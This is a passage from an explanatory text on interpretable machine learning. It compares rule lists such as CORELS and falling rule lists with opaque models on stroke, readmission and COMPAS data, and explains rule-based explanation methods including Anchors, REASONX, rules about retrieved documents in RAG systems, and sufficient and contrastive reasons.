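The main test used insurance records of 12,586 American patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Of these, 1,786 (14 per cent) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The candidate conditions were age, sex and 4,146 drugs and diagnoses. The mining step kept a little over 2,000 single conditions and pairs of conditions, each of which held for at least a tenth of the patients. One of the resulting lists follows.

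| | Conditions | Risk of stroke within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| if | hemiplegia (paralysis of one side) and age over 60 | 58.9% (53.8–63.8) |
| else if | cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% (44.8–50.7) |
| else if | transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% (19.5–28.4) |
| else if | blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% (12.2–19.6) |
| else if | altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% (12.2–20.2) |
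| else if | age 70 or under | 4.6% (3.9–5.4) |
| else | | 8.7% (7.9–9.6) |

Letham and colleagues trained and tested the method five times on different splits of the data. They compared it with several learning algorithms and with two scores that doctors calculate by hand. CHADS₂, the simpler score, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke received a higher risk estimate than one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

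| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 |
| Random forest (a vote among many trees) | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.767 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
| Decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc (an extension of CHADS₂) | 0.677 |

Letham and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method is as accurate as the best algorithms. That is true of the average over many lists, but they acknowledge that nobody can read this average as an explanation. The single list scores 0.018 below the random forest, a small loss in exchange for seven lines that fit on a card. Its lead over CHADS₂ is less impressive than it looks, because the list was trained on the same insurance database that supplied the test patients, while CHADS₂ was developed elsewhere.

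The method also did well on tic-tac-toe, where the correct rules are known. Player X wins in exactly eight ways, one for each line of three. Given the final boards, Bayesian Rule Lists found all eight and made no errors, while the greedy trees were 94 and 90 per cent accurate. A tree could also have represented the correct rules, but the greedy search did not find them.

### Lists in order of risk

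In the stroke list, the estimated risk rises slightly from the fourth line to the fifth and again at the end, so a doctor looking for the patients in most danger has to read all seven lines. *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2015) requires the estimated risk to go down from each rule to the next. This lets the reader start at the top and stop once the risk is low enough to ignore.

"Falling Rule Lists" applied its method to about 8,000 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. The top rule covers patients with bed sores who had missed appointments, and a third of them came back. Fewer than one in a hundred of the patients who matched none of the eight rules came back. The lists had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.79 for a random forest and 0.82 for logistic regression, although each list used only a handful of the more than 30 available features.

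The restriction can also rule out every useful list. Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, give an example with 19 cases, 14 of them positive. Suppose every available conjunction covers eight positive and three negative cases. Whichever comes first, its rule has a risk of 8/11 (73 per cent), and the remaining cases have a risk of 6/8 (75 per cent). The risk would rise, so the only permissible list has no rules. A two-point gap in such a small sample is probably due to chance, and Chen and Rudin propose a softer version of the restriction for such data.

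### Lists with a proof that none is better

None of these methods reveals how far its list is from the best possible one. CORELS, by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, finds a list with the lowest possible value of

R = (share of wrong predictions) + λK,

where K is the number of rules, not counting the final "else". The λ here is a penalty per rule, unlike the λ in Bayesian Rule Lists. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it corrects more than one per cent of the predictions.

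The loan model shows how the penalty works. The list with no rules refuses everyone and is wrong for six of the 16 inputs, so R = 0.375. The one-rule list "if I, approve; else refuse" is wrong for two, so R = 0.125 + λ. The two-rule list "if I and D, approve; else if I and G, approve; else refuse" makes no errors, so R = 2λ. The two-rule list is best when λ is below 0.125, the one-rule list when λ is between 0.125 and 0.25, and the empty list when λ is above 0.25.

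Checking every list would take too long, because 122 candidate conjunctions give about 1.8 million lists of up to three rules and another 211 million with four. CORELS avoids checking most of them by using *branch and bound*, which works because later rules cannot change the predictions made by earlier ones. Suppose a loan list begins with "if G". Half of the eight applicants with a guarantor lack a steady income, so either prediction is wrong for four of the 16 inputs. At λ = 0.01, every list that begins this way has R of at least 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The two-rule list above has R = 0.02, so the algorithm can discard every list beginning with "if G" without checking the rules that follow. Once it has checked or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found is provably optimal.

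A similar argument justifies mining only frequent conjunctions. Removing a rule from a list reduces the penalty by λ and adds at most one error for each case the rule covers. A rule that covers less than a fraction λ of the cases therefore never belongs in an optimal list, so a miner can ignore such conjunctions.

CORELS spends most of its running time proving that its rule list is optimal. In data on police searches in New York, where the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon, it reached the optimal list in 0.008 seconds at λ = 0.01 but needed about 70 seconds to finish. At λ = 0.0025, which permits longer lists, the whole run took almost half an hour.

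The proof of optimality applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the conjunctions in the stock, which in these experiments had one or two conditions each. More than one list can also be optimal. In the loan example, "if not I, refuse; else if no D and no G, refuse; else approve" also has R = 2λ, so two optimal lists give the same applicant different explanations.

The best-known result concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and requires answers to more than 130 questions. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. In seven of ten training runs, CORELS produced essentially the same three rules. They predict a new charge within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three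 prior offences. The CORELS lists were right about 66.5 per cent of people on average and COMPAS about 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Random forests, support vector machines and several other algorithms did no better. This is good evidence that the secret formula and its 130 questions were no more accurate than a few short rules on these records. It doesn't show that anyone can predict reoffending well, since predicting "no new charge" for everybody would already be right about 54 per cent of the time. Angelino and colleagues also warn that their lists are not causal models and cannot guide policy.

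### Rule learners against stronger models

Stroke, readmission and reoffending are all hard to predict from the available records, and on such problems a few rules predict almost as well as any other method. Rules can fall further behind on easier problems. Wang and Rudin also tested falling rule lists on spam filtering, where the lists had an AUC of 0.91 and random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression all reached 0.97. This means the lists misranked about three times as many pairs of spam and legitimate messages. For breast tumours, the lists had an AUC of 0.95 and the other methods 0.98 to 0.99. For X-ray findings in the breast, the lists had 0.82 and the others 0.83 to 0.85.

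Rule learners have improved since then, but mostly relative to one another. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) compares a new rule learner with nine other readable methods on 30 data tables. On average, the new learner was between 2.6 and 8.4 points more accurate than each of the eight rule and tree learners, but its 2.1-point lead over logistic regression was not statistically significant. Logistic regression is decades old and much simpler than the large tree ensembles and neural networks that people usually want explained, so matching it is a modest achievement.

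Optimal lists perform poorly on small samples. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) reports error scores, where lower is better, for samples of 250 cases. On the COMPAS records, CORELS scored 36.0 and boosted stumps, which add up many one-condition rules, scored 33.1. On the College dataset, CORELS scored 24.9 and RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules, scored 15.6. CORELS beat both methods on stroke data with a score of 4.9, but its score did not vary between runs, which suggests that it predicted "no stroke" for everybody. Across the datasets, its average rank was 4.4, behind boosted stumps at 2.9 and RuleFit at 3.1. Because boosted stumps and RuleFit both sum many rules to make a prediction, no single rule explains it.

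Some recent work uses opaque models to find better rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) trains a large ensemble of trees and selects between 5 and 30 rules from it. On four datasets, these rules predicted better than readable models of the same size that other algorithms built directly from the data. According to the paper, this is probably because freely selected rules can fit more than the compact trees the other algorithms had to produce. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) uses neural networks trained in advance on many tables to propose the conjunctions, which it passes to CORELS and a similar method. The resulting classifiers performed within about 1.5 per cent of those built by exhaustive mining, with far fewer rules to choose from.

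How much accuracy is lost by using readable rules depends on the problem. The loss was close to zero for predicting reoffending and substantial for detecting spam. All of these tests used tables whose columns people could read, which is the easiest setting for a rule learner.

### What a rule means in its place

Even a perfectly accurate list can mislead a reader who looks only at the rule that fired. The CN2 list for the loan model was "if not I, refuse; else if D, approve; else if G, approve; else refuse". For an applicant with a steady income and low debt, the second rule fires, and the explanation is "low debt, therefore approved". Eight of the 16 inputs have low debt, but the model refuses four of them because they lack a steady income. The rule therefore has a precision of one half on its own, but a precision of 1 in the list, because the first rule has already refused everyone without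 a steady income.

A case reaches a rule only after failing every rule above it. If the conjunctions in the list are a₁, a₂ and so on, the full condition for the k-th rule is

not a₁ and … and not aₖ₋₁ and aₖ.

For the second loan rule, this correctly gives "I and D". For the third, it gives "I and no D and G", where "no D" is unnecessary, a fault that decision trees share. With longer rules, the full condition can also stop being a plain conjunction. This happens from the second line of the stroke list onwards, because the opposite of "hemiplegia and age over 60" is "no hemiplegia, or age 60 or under".

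In practice, people read the short form, which can be misleading. The stroke list gives a risk of 4.6 per cent for "age 70 or under", but a 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke matches the third rule or an earlier one, and so has a risk of at least 23.8 per cent. Falling lists have the same problem. In Wang and Rudin's list for breast tumours, the fourth rule is "irregular shape", with a 63 per cent risk of cancer. But the first rule already covers irregular tumours in patients aged 60 and over, whose risk is 85 per cent, and the second covers tumours with spiky margins in patients aged 45 and over. The 63 per cent figure therefore applies only to patients under 60, and among those aged 45 to 59 only to tumours without spiky margins.

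Changing the order of the rules can change the predictions. Swapping the first two loan rules makes the list approve every input with low debt, including the four without a steady income, which the model refuses.

The order of the rules doesn't matter when they all predict the same class, as in the COMPAS comparison. Anyone with more than three prior offences gets the prediction "new charge", whichever rules come before that one, so readers can interpret each rule by itself. But a prediction of "no new charge" comes from the final "else", so explaining it requires showing that the person meets none of the three rules' conditions.

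### Rules without an order

In an unordered rule set, each rule applies independently of the others, as "I and D" and "I and G" do for approvals in the loan model. If a set contains rules for both classes, a single case can satisfy rules that make conflicting predictions.

In Logical Analysis of Data, patterns can conflict on a new case. Suppose an analyst selects four prime patterns from the six loan files, with "I and D" and "I and G" for approval, and "no I" and "no G and no E" for refusal. Together they classify all six cases correctly. A new applicant has a steady income and low debt, but no guarantor and only short employment. This applicant matches "I and D", which counts toward approval, and "no G and no E", which counts toward refusal.

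Lejeune and colleagues describe how the method settles such conflicts. Each pattern gets a weight, positive for approval and negative for refusal, and the sign of the total decides. With equal weights, this applicant satisfies half of the patterns on each side, so the total is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and the method leaves the case undecided. Another common choice is to weight each pattern by the number of cases it covers in the files. The two patterns for approval cover two cases each, while "no I" covers two and "no G and no E" covers one. After scaling each side to add up to 1, the total is 2/4 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the method approves. Both choices are reasonable. Under either, "no guarantor and short employment, therefore refused" only counts toward refusal, and a reader who sees that rule alone cannot tell that other rules can outweigh it.

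Putting the rules into a list afterwards removes the conflicts but can reduce accuracy. Wang and Rudin took unordered rules from a program called nFoil and sorted them by risk. On the breast X-ray data, the resulting list had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the rules that their own method had chosen for use in a list. When they used their method to select and order the nFoil rules, the AUC was even lower, at 0.67. nFoil had supplied only eight rules, which were not chosen to work in sequence, while frequent-pattern mining had supplied 43.

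## Rules fitted to an opaque model

Replacing an opaque model with a rule learner is not always possible. For instance, a lender may buy its credit scores from another company. Anyone who wants to explain those scores can only *query* the model, which means sending it an input and recording its prediction. A program can query the model with thousands of invented applicants and look for a short rule that fits the predictions. The rule it finds depends partly on the applicants it invents.

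### What makes a rule an anchor

Ribeiro and colleagues call a rule an *anchor* for an input if the input meets the rule's conditions and the rule's precision is high enough. If x is the input, f the model and A the rule, then

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z | A).

D(z | A) is a source of variations on the input x that all satisfy the rule A. For a review, the program keeps the words in the rule and replaces the others with random words of the same part of speech, favoring similar ones. For a photograph, it keeps some regions and covers the rest with another picture. For a table, it keeps the rule's conditions and draws the other entries from a validation set, data held back from training.

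The required precision, τ, is usually 0.95. Nobody can calculate the precision exactly for an arbitrary opaque model, so the requirement is statistical:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05.

With τ = 0.95, a rule may be wrong for one in twenty of the inputs it covers, and with δ = 0.05 there is a one-in-twenty risk of accepting a rule that falls short of that standard. If a rule's true precision were only 0.95, the probability of drawing 59 samples without an exception would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. This is just below δ, so 59 such samples are enough for a single test, but the algorithm makes many tests and needs more.

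The best rule is the one with the widest coverage among those that pass. Checking every candidate rule is rarely possible, since an input with 30 features has more than a billion subsets of facts.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

The search starts with the empty rule, which covers every input, and adds one condition at a time. Take the loan applicant with a steady income, low debt, long employment and no guarantor, and let all 16 inputs be equally likely. The first two steps compare these candidates:

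| Step | Candidate for "approve" | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 6/8 |
| 1 | D | 4/8 |
| 1 | E | 3/8 |
| 1 | no G | 2/8 |
| 2 | I and D | 4/4 |
| 2 | I and E | 3/4 |
| 2 | I and no G | 2/4 |

The search selects "I" in the first step, but that rule's precision is below 0.95, so the search extends it. "I and D" has a precision of 1, so the search stops.

This simple version never revises a choice, and it ignores coverage. Suppose that half of all applicants have a steady income (I), four in five have low debt (D) and half have a guarantor (G), all independently. For an applicant with all three, the search first picks "I", which has a precision of 0.9. Adding either D or G then raises the precision to 1, so the search could choose either, even though "I and D" covers 40 per cent of applicants and "I and G" only 25 per cent.

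The full algorithm therefore uses *beam search*, as CN2 does, and keeps the ten most precise candidates after each step. It returns the anchor with the highest coverage it has found. Once it has an anchor, it can drop every candidate with lower coverage, because adding conditions never increases a rule's coverage.

### Choosing between candidates by sampling

The precisions in the table come from the model's formula. With an opaque model, the program has to estimate them from queries, and using the same number for every candidate would be wasteful. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate corresponds to a machine, and to play it the program draws an input that satisfies the candidate, queries the model, and scores 1 if the prediction matches the original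 prediction and 0 otherwise.

An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a range of plausible precisions for each candidate. In each round, it samples once for the leader, which is the candidate with the highest average so far, and once for the rival whose range extends highest. It stops when the top of the rival's range is at most ε above the bottom of the leader's. Ribeiro and colleagues use ε = 0.1, so with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the winner's true precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's. In the first loan step, "no G" soon drops out, and most queries go to "I" and "D". If the winner's range still includes 0.95, the program keeps sampling until the whole range lies above or below it.

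Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets, with three kinds of model on each. On new cases, average precision was between 93.4 and 99.7 per cent and reached the 95 per cent target in seven of the nine combinations. Coverage varied much more, from 28.6 per cent for a logistic regression on Lending Club loans to 1.1 per cent for a neural network that predicted rearrest. LIME's weighted sums were right only 66 to 81 per cent of the time when applied to every case, however distant, and students took longer to apply them than to apply anchors.

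A rule that covers one or two per cent of cases explains little of the model's overall behaviour, so Ribeiro and colleagues also pick a small set of anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. For boosted trees that predicted rearrest, a single anchor covered 4.8 per cent of cases on average, and ten well-chosen anchors covered about half.

Predictions near the model's decision boundary produce long rules. The model gave one man in the census records a 57 per cent probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor required nine of his 12 recorded facts, including his country, race, occupation and age group. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

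Anchors can also contradict one another, because they allow exceptions. If the loan model's explainer used a threshold of 0.75, both "I, therefore approved" and "no D, therefore refused" would qualify as anchors. An applicant with a steady income and high debt meets the conditions of both. Conflicts are less likely at a threshold of 0.95, but Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user when one occurs.

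### Reading rules off a small tree

LORE, which gave the German credit applicant a rule with four conditions, fits a small decision tree instead of testing rules one by one. It generates artificial cases close to the input, labels them by querying the model, and trains the tree on them. The rule is the path from the top of the tree to the leaf where the input ends up. Paths to leaves with a different prediction describe changes to the input that would alter the result.

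Suppose the loan applicant's neighborhood consists of the original input and the four inputs that differ from it in one feature. The model refuses the applicant without a steady income and the one with high debt, and approves the other three. A tree that tests income and then debt matches the model on all five. One of its rules, "I and D, therefore approved", is true of the whole model. Another, "I and no D, therefore refused", is wrong for half of the inputs it covers, because the model approves applicants with high debt if they have a guarantor. The neighborhood contained no such applicant, so the tree does not include this exception.

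REASONX, a tool by State and colleagues, starts from a finished decision tree and translates each path into linear constraints, which a solver can combine with further constraints from the user. The tree can be the model itself, or it can imitate the whole model or only its behavior near one input. State and colleagues illustrate the method with a tree with a single test, x₁ + x₂ < 5. Suppose that x₁ is existing debt and x₂ the requested loan, both in thousands of dollars, and that the tree approves if the test is true. An applicant with a debt of 2 who requests 2 gets the rule "total below 5, therefore approved". If the user leaves the loan amount open, the solver returns "a loan below 3". With the debt fixed, it can also find the smallest change that leads to a refusal, which is raising the loan to 3. Users can add background knowledge, such as that age can't decrease, and the solver will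 discard any answer that violates it.

These answers are exact for the tree. If the tree only imitates an opaque model, they are no better than the imitation. In the earlier comparison with Anchors on 100 people, the trees imitated the whole model and agreed with it on 92 to 95 per cent of cases. With the stricter precision target of 0.95, the results were:

| Method | People who got a rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per rule |
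|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 100 | 2.66 | 0.930 | 17.4% | 0.303 |
| REASONX, tree of depth 3 | 70 | 2.97 | 0.979 | 69.4% | 0.009 |
| REASONX, tree of depth 4 | 71 | 3.03 | 0.982 | 66.7% | 0.009 |
| REASONX, tree of depth 5 | 76 | 4.00 | 0.988 | 60.2% | 0.010 |

REASONX was about 30 times faster because it only looks up a path, while Anchors queries the model again for each person. But these times exclude set-up, and REASONX needs a trained tree before it can start. The precision figures also cover different groups of people. The REASONX average leaves out those who got no rule, while Anchors also explains these harder cases.

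A tree's leaves do not overlap, so the shallowest tree's average coverage of 69.4 per cent is possible only if a single leaf contains at least that share of the population. Most people who got a rule from that tree must therefore have got the same one. That rule is broad and precise, but it describes the typical case rather than anything particular to the person. Anchors runs a new search for each person and finds shorter, narrower rules.

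Trees fitted near one input avoid this problem but depend on how the program generates neighboring inputs. In their experiments, State and colleagues varied only the continuous features and kept categories such as occupation fixed. A tree cannot use a feature that never varies, so the rules could not include occupation even if the model relied on it. On German credit data, the local trees agreed with the model on 95.2 per cent of cases, yet REASONX produced results for only 65 of 100 people. State and colleagues attribute the missing results to neighborhoods so narrow that the model made the same prediction throughout.

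### Where the samples come from

A fitted rule's precision depends on the population the program samples from. Suppose the lender's records contain four kinds of applicant.

| Share of records | I | D | G | E | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | yes | yes | no | yes | approved |
| 20% | yes | no | yes | no | approved |
| 20% | yes | no | no | no | refused |
| 20% | no | yes | no | no | refused |

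Every applicant with long employment also has a steady income and low debt, so the model approves them all. A program can sample inputs for testing the rule "E, therefore approved" in at least three reasonable ways. It can draw only records that satisfy the rule, draw any record and change the employment entry to "long", or ignore the records and draw from all 16 possible inputs with equal probability. The methods give the following precisions.

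| Conditions for "approve" | Matching records only | Any record, edited to match | All 16 inputs equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| I | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| I and D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the anchor search uses only matching records, it finds "E" in its first step. No other anchor has wider coverage, so the explanation is "long employment, therefore approved". But the model ignores employment. When all inputs are equally likely, "E" has a precision of 6/16, the same as a rule with no conditions. The other two methods both lead to "I and D".

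Ribeiro and colleagues define precision over inputs that satisfy the rule, which corresponds to drawing records that already match it. For tables, they describe fixing the rule's conditions and sampling the rest of the row as a whole, which sounds more like editing a record to match. Here, the difference determines whether the explanation mentions a feature that the model never uses.

Real records have the advantage of describing the people to whom readers will apply the rule. Anyone who uses "long employment, therefore approved" to predict the next decision will be right as long as new applicants resemble the old ones. Equal sampling gives combinations that hardly ever occur as much weight as common ones. In the census data, it would often pair the relationship "husband" with the sex "female". The model was trained on no such people, and most readers have little interest in its predictions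 for them.

Sampling all inputs equally is useful because it separates features that occur together in the records. Nobody in the records has long employment without the other two advantages, so the records cannot show whether the model uses employment. The rule would fail for a long-employed applicant with high debt and no guarantor. State and colleagues sample uniformly when they estimate how well a rule for the opposite prediction matches an opaque model. By default, they draw 10,000 points from the region the rule describes. They note that this requires no extra data and that real data may include too few cases in a small region. But they acknowledge that it ignores dependencies between features, so the estimate can differ from the rule's fidelity on real cases.

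Unrealistic inputs are sometimes revealing. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a system that answers questions about pictures. When asked what animal was featured in a picture of a dog, the system answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system gave the same answer when the program changed the question to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" No user would ask that, but the answer shows that the system largely ignored the rest of the question. Ribeiro and colleagues are more cautious about photographs. They call their altered images quite unrealistic and do not think the resulting rules allow comparisons between pictures.

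Records are better for predicting decisions about similar people, and equal sampling is better for finding out which features the model uses. Computing both precisions takes little computation and is useful because a large gap between them, as with "E", may mean that a condition only accompanies the features the model uses.

### Rules that change from run to run

Because sampling is random, two runs on the same input can return different rules. With a tolerance of 0.1, candidates whose precisions differ by less than 0.1 can be ranked in either order. Rules close to the precision threshold are also unstable. For example, "I" had a precision of exactly 0.95 in the earlier population where nine in ten applicants had low debt, so one run might accept it while another adds a condition and returns "I and D".

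Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, avoid the step-by-step search. They draw a fixed sample of inputs, query the model for each, and have a constraint solver choose at most k of the input's facts so that the resulting rule makes as few errors as possible on the sample. Inputs that don't meet the conditions count as predictions of the opposite class. The method comes with a guarantee that the expected error is within ε of the best achievable, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

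(2/ε²)(k ln d + ln(2/δ)),

where d is the number of yes/no features. For 60 features, five conditions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 4,800 samples. The guarantee holds on average over inputs, so the rule for a particular person may be much worse.

The solver does not directly optimize precision. On the 16 loan inputs, the rule "I" wrongly approves two applicants and "I and D" misses two approvals, so the method would score them equally, although only "I and D" has no exceptions.

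Koriche and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on neural networks trained on 25 datasets. Using 1,000 uniformly drawn inputs, they measured how often the model's prediction differed from the original when the rule's conditions held. With rules of up to five conditions, their method had an average error below 20 per cent on 20 datasets, while Anchors' errors ranged from 28 to 97 per cent. On four datasets where they varied the sample size, their method improved with more samples, while Anchors' results fluctuated.

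The comparison is less damaging to Anchors than these figures suggest. Koriche and colleagues attribute some of the worst results to rules that predicted a different class from the model's own prediction for the input. An anchor by definition has the model's prediction, so this points to a problem in the software or the set-up. They do not report what Anchors sampled from. If it sampled from real records, a test on uniform inputs would count against it for describing a different population. They also report a tolerance of 99 per cent, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 10 per cent. Taken literally, a tolerance that high would allow the algorithm to select between candidates almost without sampling. The experiment is still evidence that Anchors can be unreliable in practice, but it measured errors, not how often the conditions changed. The solver is also much slower, and often reached its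 limit of 60 seconds, while Anchors took less than one.

Rules can also change when the model changes. State and colleagues split the census records in half, trained a small tree on each half, and compared the two trees' rules for the same person. Both rules used capital gains, education and age, and only the limit on capital gains changed, from 5,095.5 to 5,119. The rules differed more in another comparison, which used two kinds of model. A person's rule used capital gains and age for a decision tree, but capital gains and education for a tree that imitated a boosted ensemble, even though both models predicted the same income class.

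### Rules about retrieved documents

Large language models have no short list of features to use as conditions, but many systems built on them work with a small set of documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) uses the presence or absence of each document as a condition, which anyone can check without interpreting the text.

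Their method produces two kinds of rule. A *retention rule* means that the output passes a given test whenever the system keeps certain sources. An *omission rule* means that the output passes whenever the system leaves certain sources out. The user chooses the test, such as whether the answer is correct, and a second language model can apply it. Unlike anchors, these rules allow no exceptions. If s is the full set of sources, a retention rule for a subset s′ requires the output to pass for every set t with s′ ⊆ t ⊆ s.

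Rorseth and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends an ineffective treatment for long Covid after retrieving three documents. The three sources have eight subsets, which form a *lattice*, a diagram with the full set at the top, the empty set at the bottom, and a link wherever two sets differ by one source. The search for retention rules starts at the top and works down one level at a time. Suppose that document 2 causes the bad recommendation:

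1. The full set {1, 2, 3} leads to the bad recommendation, so it is a valid rule, though not a useful one.
2. On the next level, {1, 2} and {2, 3} also lead to it, but {1, 3} does not. No subset of {1, 3} can now be a valid rule, because keeping that subset does not prevent the good answer that {1, 3} produced. The search skips {1}, {3} and the empty set without querying the model.
3. Only {2} is left to test, and it leads to the bad recommendation.

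The search needs five queries instead of eight and reports the shortest rule, "if document 2 is included, the system recommends an ineffective treatment". Anchors starts with no conditions and adds them, while this search starts with all the sources and removes them, because a rule without exceptions is valid only if every larger set of sources passes the test. The search accounts for every combination of sources, so the result doesn't depend on a sampling distribution. A second version looks for both kinds of rule in one pass and can reuse answers, because leaving out document 2 is the same as keeping documents 1 and 3.

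Rorseth and colleagues tested the search on 50 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two documents. They added irrelevant documents to bring the total for each question to ten, which gives 1,024 subsets. With GPT-5 Mini, finding all retention rules for correct answers took about 500 queries per question, and finding all omission rules for incorrect answers took about 250. The combined search took about 750, so at this size it saved almost no queries over two separate searches. Ten sources is about the practical limit, since 20 would have more than a million subsets.

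Rorseth and colleagues checked the rules against those implied by the dataset's labels. Keeping both necessary documents should always produce a correct answer, and leaving out either should always produce an incorrect one. They used five documents per question and three models: GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The searches found nearly all the expected retention rules, but also many unexpected ones. Nearly all the omission rules they found were expected, but they missed many other expected ones. These mismatches arose mainly because the models often answered correctly without the necessary documents. Sometimes the models seemed to know the answer from training, and sometimes a supposedly irrelevant document helped. One question asked whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, and documents about early Beastie Boys songs contained dates that settled it.

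These mismatches are errors only if the dataset's labels are the standard. If a model answers correctly whenever its input includes a particular document, the rule for that document is true of the model, even if the labels imply otherwise. The unexpected rules may be the most useful result for someone who wants to know whether a system depends on its sources.

Random variation in the answers is a more direct threat to rules without exceptions. A rule about one of five documents depends on 16 inputs. If the answer to each independently passes the test 98 per cent of the time, all 16 will pass in only about 72 per cent of runs. Rorseth and colleagues repeated each query up to ten times and took the majority result, but this barely changed how well the rules matched the expected ones. Chance variation therefore mattered much less in these experiments than the models' ability to answer without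 the documents.

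## When a rule's conditions are sufficient or necessary for the prediction

A rule that passes thousands of sampled tests can still fail on an input that was not sampled. The search for rules about retrieved documents avoided this by accounting for every combination of ten documents, but 30 yes/no features allow more than a billion inputs. Logic solvers can rule out exceptions among that many inputs without listing them, but they need the model's formula, trees or weights, whereas sampling methods need only its predictions.

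### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let v be the input to explain and f the model. A set S of features is a *sufficient reason* for the prediction f(v) if

f(x) = f(v) for every possible input x that has the same values as v on S.

A sufficient reason is *minimal* if the prediction is no longer guaranteed once any feature is dropped from S. A sufficient reason can be written as a rule whose conditions are the input's values for the features in S and whose conclusion is the prediction. The rule has a precision of 1 in every population, because every possible input that meets its conditions gets that prediction. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) call minimal sufficient reasons abductive explanations and treat them as answers to why the model made its prediction.

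A *contrastive reason* answers the question of why the model did not predict something else. It is a set C of features for which

f(x) ≠ f(v) for some possible input x that has the same values as v outside C.

A set of features C is a contrastive reason for a prediction if changing the features in C alone can change the prediction. It is minimal if no smaller subset of C is also a contrastive reason.

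In this example, a loan applicant has a steady income (I), low debt (D), a guarantor (G) and long employment. The model approves anyone with a steady income and low debt, whatever their other features, so {I, D} is a sufficient reason. It is minimal because neither feature alone guarantees approval. By the same argument, {I, G} is a minimal sufficient reason, and there are no others. The minimal contrastive reasons are {I} and {D, G}. Losing the steady income leads to a refusal, and so does losing both the low debt and the guarantor, but losing only one of those two does not, because the other makes up for it. Long employment appears in none of these sets.

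The approval therefore has two correct explanations, and the definition doesn't favor either. Other predictions can have many more. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions, an applicant who meets all 21 has 352,716 minimal sufficient reasons, one for every way to choose 11 conditions. A program that prints one of them gives a correct explanation, but the applicant may wrongly conclude that the other ten conditions were irrelevant.

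### How each kind of reason determines the other

A *hitting set* shares at least one element with every set in a given family. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace this result to Reiter's work on inconsistent sets of statements.

A sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing only the features in some contrastive reason could change the prediction while every feature of the sufficient reason kept its value, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient reason. Conversely, any set of features that overlaps with every contrastive reason is sufficient, because the features outside it cannot include a whole contrastive reason, so no change to them alters the prediction.

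For the applicant above, a set that meets both {I} and {D, G} must contain I and at least one of D and G, so the minimal choices are {I, D} and {I, G}. Conversely, a set meets both {I, D} and {I, G} if it contains I or both D and G.

An applicant with a steady income, high debt and no guarantor has the opposite pattern. The refusal has one minimal sufficient reason, {D, G}, because high debt without a guarantor always leads to refusal. It has two minimal contrastive reasons, {D} and {G}, because either paying off debt or finding a guarantor would lead to approval. The contrastive reasons are more useful to this applicant, who wants to know what to change. Programs can use the duality to list explanations, since each new reason of one kind narrows the search for reasons of the other kind.

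### Superfluous conditions in readable models

The reason a readable model gives for a prediction is not always minimal. Suppose a decision tree for the loan model first checks whether debt is low. If it is, the decision depends only on income. If debt is high, the application is refused unless there is a guarantor, in which case the decision again depends on income. An applicant with high debt, a guarantor and a steady income follows the path "no D and G and I, therefore approved". The condition "no D" is superfluous because G and I are sufficient for approval.

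This is easy to check on the tree. A set of features is sufficient for an approval if it conflicts with every path that ends in refusal. There are three such paths: "D and no I", "no D and G and no I", and "no D and no G". A steady income (I) conflicts with the first two and a guarantor (G) with the third, so {I, G} is sufficient.

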